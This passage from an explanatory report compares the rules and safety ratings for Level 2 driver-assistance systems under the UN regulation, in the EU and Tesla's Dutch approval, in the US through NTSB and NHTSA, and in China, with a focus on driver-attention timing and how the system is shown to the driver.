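The nearest item on the list is the need for the driver to take a specific action, such as steering. The car must also have automatic emergency braking, which other UN regulations cover. Night performance is still a gap in those regulations. The UN working group on emergency braking agreed in November 2026 that night tests with pedestrians were a priority, according to GlobalAutoRegs, a website that tracks vehicle regulations.

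No clause requires a display of the car's surroundings or a test of whether such a display matches the driving software. Messages must help the driver understand the system's "intended control outputs", meaning how it plans to steer, brake or accelerate. A line showing the planned path would do this, and a simple arrow might too. A carmaker could probably replace a display of detected objects with a generated picture like Tesla's Reality View and still comply, as long as the picture did not confuse drivers.

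### When the driver stops watching

The regulation is most specific about the driver's attention. The 01 series sets these latest times for the first request:

| Driver's behavior | First request |
|---|---|
| Hands off the wheel when they should be on it | 5 seconds, or up to 10 if the driver is watching the road |
| Looking away in hands-on driving | 5 seconds |
| Looking away in hands-free driving, up to 60 km/h | 5 seconds |
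| Looking away in hands-free driving at 130 km/h | 3.5 seconds |

For hands-free speeds between 60 and 130 km/h,

time limit in seconds = 5 − 1.5 × (speed − 60) / 70

At the San Antonio driver's speed of 120 km/h, the limit would be 3.7 seconds. Ford's timer allowed 5 seconds, and the car traveled 43 meters in the extra 1.3 seconds.

If the driver keeps looking away, the car must issue a stronger request within three seconds and begin an automatic stop within another ten. At 130 km/h, a hands-free car could therefore travel almost 600 meters from when the driver looks away to when it begins to stop. Under the 01 series, the system must also lock drivers out for at least 30 minutes if, for example, they ignore the warnings until the car begins an automatic stop.

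A glance back at the road must last at least 0.2 seconds to count, the same minimum as in the Ford system that the NTSB criticized. Carmakers must set a longer minimum where the situation calls for it. The 01 series adds that if a driver looks back at the road after an eyes-on request but then looks away for at least one of the next two seconds, the system must immediately issue another request.

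This might have helped in San Antonio if, after his last alert, the driver looked up no more than six seconds before impact. His next look at the screen would then have triggered an alert about four seconds before impact, barely in time to stop. If he looked up earlier, his next look at the screen would not have triggered the alert.

In hands-free driving, the car must also alert a driver whose gaze has not moved for a "significant" time. This might catch someone staring at a phone held in front of the windshield, as the Philadelphia driver may have been, but the carmaker decides how long is significant.

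ETSC's *UN endorsement of new assisted driving rules* (2026) objects that a driver who is looking ahead is not necessarily mentally ready to intervene. UNECE acknowledges in the regulation's introduction that monitoring systems cannot directly assess mental readiness.

### Tesla's European approval

The Dutch vehicle authority, RDW, approved Tesla's system on April 10, 2026, after 18 months of testing. Eleven other EU countries have since recognized the approval, most recently Italy on November 19, according to Tesla Mag's *« Avec possibilité de vote »* (2026). An EU committee may vote on December 15 on extending the approval to the whole bloc, but it could postpone the decision again.

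Approval needs at least 15 of the 27 member states, representing at least 65 percent of the EU's population. The 12 countries that already allow the system have 28.6 percent. Adding Germany, which supports EU approval, would raise this to 47.1 percent. Adding France as well would bring the total to 14 countries and 62.4 percent, just short of both thresholds.

TechCentral.ie's *Tesla's Christmas wish* reports that France has said it will not authorize the system as it stands, but Tesla Mag says the French government has not made its position public. According to the Danish road authority, a rejection would end the Dutch approval and the national approvals based on it after six months.

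Regulators' clearest objection about driver information was to the system's name. In October, after Germany's transport ministry objected, Tesla renamed Full Self-Driving (Supervised) Tesla Assisted Driving in Europe. The UN regulation prohibits carmakers from describing a system in ways that mislead customers about its abilities or level of automation.

Regulators have also objected to how the system handles speed. Sweden's transport administration opposed approval unless Tesla removed a setting that lets the car exceed the speed limit, and France raised concerns about speeding and driver attention. Tesla agreed with Germany to cap the setting at 10 percent over the limit, down from as much as 50 percent. UN Regulation No. 171 does not allow drivers to set any default margin above the speed limit.

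RDW said in June that nearly 40,000 Teslas had covered about 24 million kilometers with the system "without any relevant incidents". This is encouraging, but the distance is too short to reveal much about fatal crashes. A safe European country typically has roughly five deaths per billion kilometers, which would mean only about 0.1 deaths over that distance without the system.

Tesla's evidence also has weaknesses. *Tesla FSD Europe approval faces safety doubts*, published by The News, reports that seven traffic-safety researchers told Reuters Tesla's samples were too unequal in size to compare crash rates. Tesla's engineers had driven the cars using FSD for at most hundreds of thousands of miles, compared with hundreds of millions for manually driven Teslas. Tesla instead relied on measures such as hard braking and horn use, some of which the researchers considered poor indicators of crash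 danger.

### The United States

American carmakers do not need government approval before selling a Level 2 system. NHTSA can investigate defects and order recalls, and it requires manufacturers to report certain crashes, but it usually acts after a system is on the road. The NTSB found that the lack of federal guidance had led to safety-critical gaps in how carmakers design these systems.

In letters from the NTSB dated April 14, 2026, the board made six new recommendations:

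- **To the Department of Transportation:** issue guidelines for partial automation that cover its known limits, driver engagement and maximum speeds.
- **To NHTSA:** require Level 2 cars to notify their manufacturers of crashes; require them to record driver alerts and system faults; and require driver monitoring that adds up short glances and detects phones in the driver's line of sight.
- **To Ford:** make the same improvements to its driver monitoring; and require emergency braking to be on during BlueCruise, with tighter limits on speeding.

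None of these specifically calls for showing drivers what the car has detected. The NTSB cannot force anyone to adopt its recommendations, and it asked for replies within 90 days. NHTSA was already researching how to test whether monitoring systems reduce distraction. The NTSB closed three older recommendations on crash data, two of them to NHTSA, as "unacceptable action".

A new federal standard for automatic emergency braking, FMVSS 127, covers braking for stationary vehicles whether or not partial automation is on. NHTSA issued it in 2024, and most new cars must comply by September 2029. In its tests, a car must avoid hitting a stopped vehicle from up to 50 mph without the driver's help, and from up to 62 mph if the driver also brakes. At higher speeds, up to 90 mph, the system must still warn and brake, but the standard does not specify how much it must slow the car.

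The NTSB says the standard addresses the circumstances of both BlueCruise crashes, but both Fords were traveling faster than the speeds at which the standard requires proof that a car can avoid a collision.

### China

China is writing its own mandatory standard for combined driver assistance, its term for Level 2. In September 2025, the industry ministry released a draft that proposed a start date of January 1, 2027. In January 2026, China's representative told a UN working group that the standard was still in development, according to GlobalAutoRegs' *ADAS task force status report to GRVA* (2026).

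At the same meeting, China and Norway asked for evidence that the earlier versions of the UN regulation were safe enough. The chair of the drafting group replied that the amendments were meant to cover new uses rather than fix safety problems. That does not answer the question, because new uses may depend on the same driver monitoring as the old ones.

### What safety ratings add

Safety ratings can set stricter standards than the law, but carmakers can ignore them if they accept a poor score. In March 2024, IIHS published its first ratings of the safeguards in partial automation. Of 14 systems, it rated one "acceptable", two "marginal" and 11 "poor", including Ford's BlueCruise and Tesla's FSD. To score well, a system must monitor the driver's gaze and hands and escalate its alerts quickly, and it must not work when emergency braking is off or the driver's seat belt is unfastened.

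Euro NCAP grades assisted-driving systems on how much they help the driver and how well they keep the driver engaged. The engagement score covers status displays, driver monitoring and the accuracy of consumer information. When Euro NCAP introduced the grades in 2020, only the lower of the two scores counted toward the total, so a carmaker could not offset weak driver engagement with better steering. Tesla's Model 3 scored 87 for assistance but 36 for engagement, and received a "moderate" grade.

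These rules and ratings would catch some of the failures found in crashes and experiments:

| Failure | What addresses it | What remains |
|---|---|---|
| Brief looks at the road reset the attention timer | Euro NCAP's running total; the UN rule on looking away again | The UN rule applies only just after an alert |
| A phone blocks the driver's view of the road | The UN rule on an unmoving gaze | It covers only hands-free driving |
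| Emergency braking is off during automation | IIHS ratings; the UN requirement for working safety systems | No US law prevents it |
| The car does not brake for a stopped vehicle | The US braking standard | Avoidance tests stop at 62 mph |
| The driver sees an obstacle and waits for the car to act | Clear information about the system's limits | Half an hour of training did not prevent this in Volvo's experiments |
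| The display does not match the driving software | Nothing specific | A driver may trust a false picture |

A closed-course test like the one needed for Reality View could cover the last two failures if testers also recorded whether ordinary drivers intervened. Such a test would be expensive, and its results might not hold after the next software update.

### Objections to stricter rules

Carmakers and suppliers generally prefer rules that set a result and leave the design to them. The UN regulation largely does this, letting each carmaker choose the form of most messages and define which parts of the driver's view count as relevant. This freedom is useful because experiments have produced conflicting results on how much information to show, and a detailed rule could lock in a poor display. But this freedom also lets two cars use different signals for the same state. UNECE acknowledges a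 need for common messages and controls across manufacturers.

CLEPA, the European suppliers' association, has objected to stricter requirements for attention warnings. According to GlobalAutoRegs, CLEPA wants the requirements to be no stricter than Euro NCAP's and sees no need to measure positive predictive value (the share of warnings that are correct) or specificity (the share of attentive periods without a false alarm).

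Regulators have good reason not to set a target for positive predictive value. As with collision warnings, it depends on how common the real problem is, so a figure from a test would not apply on the road. Specificity does not depend on this, and without a target for it, a carmaker could pass by making the system warn too often.
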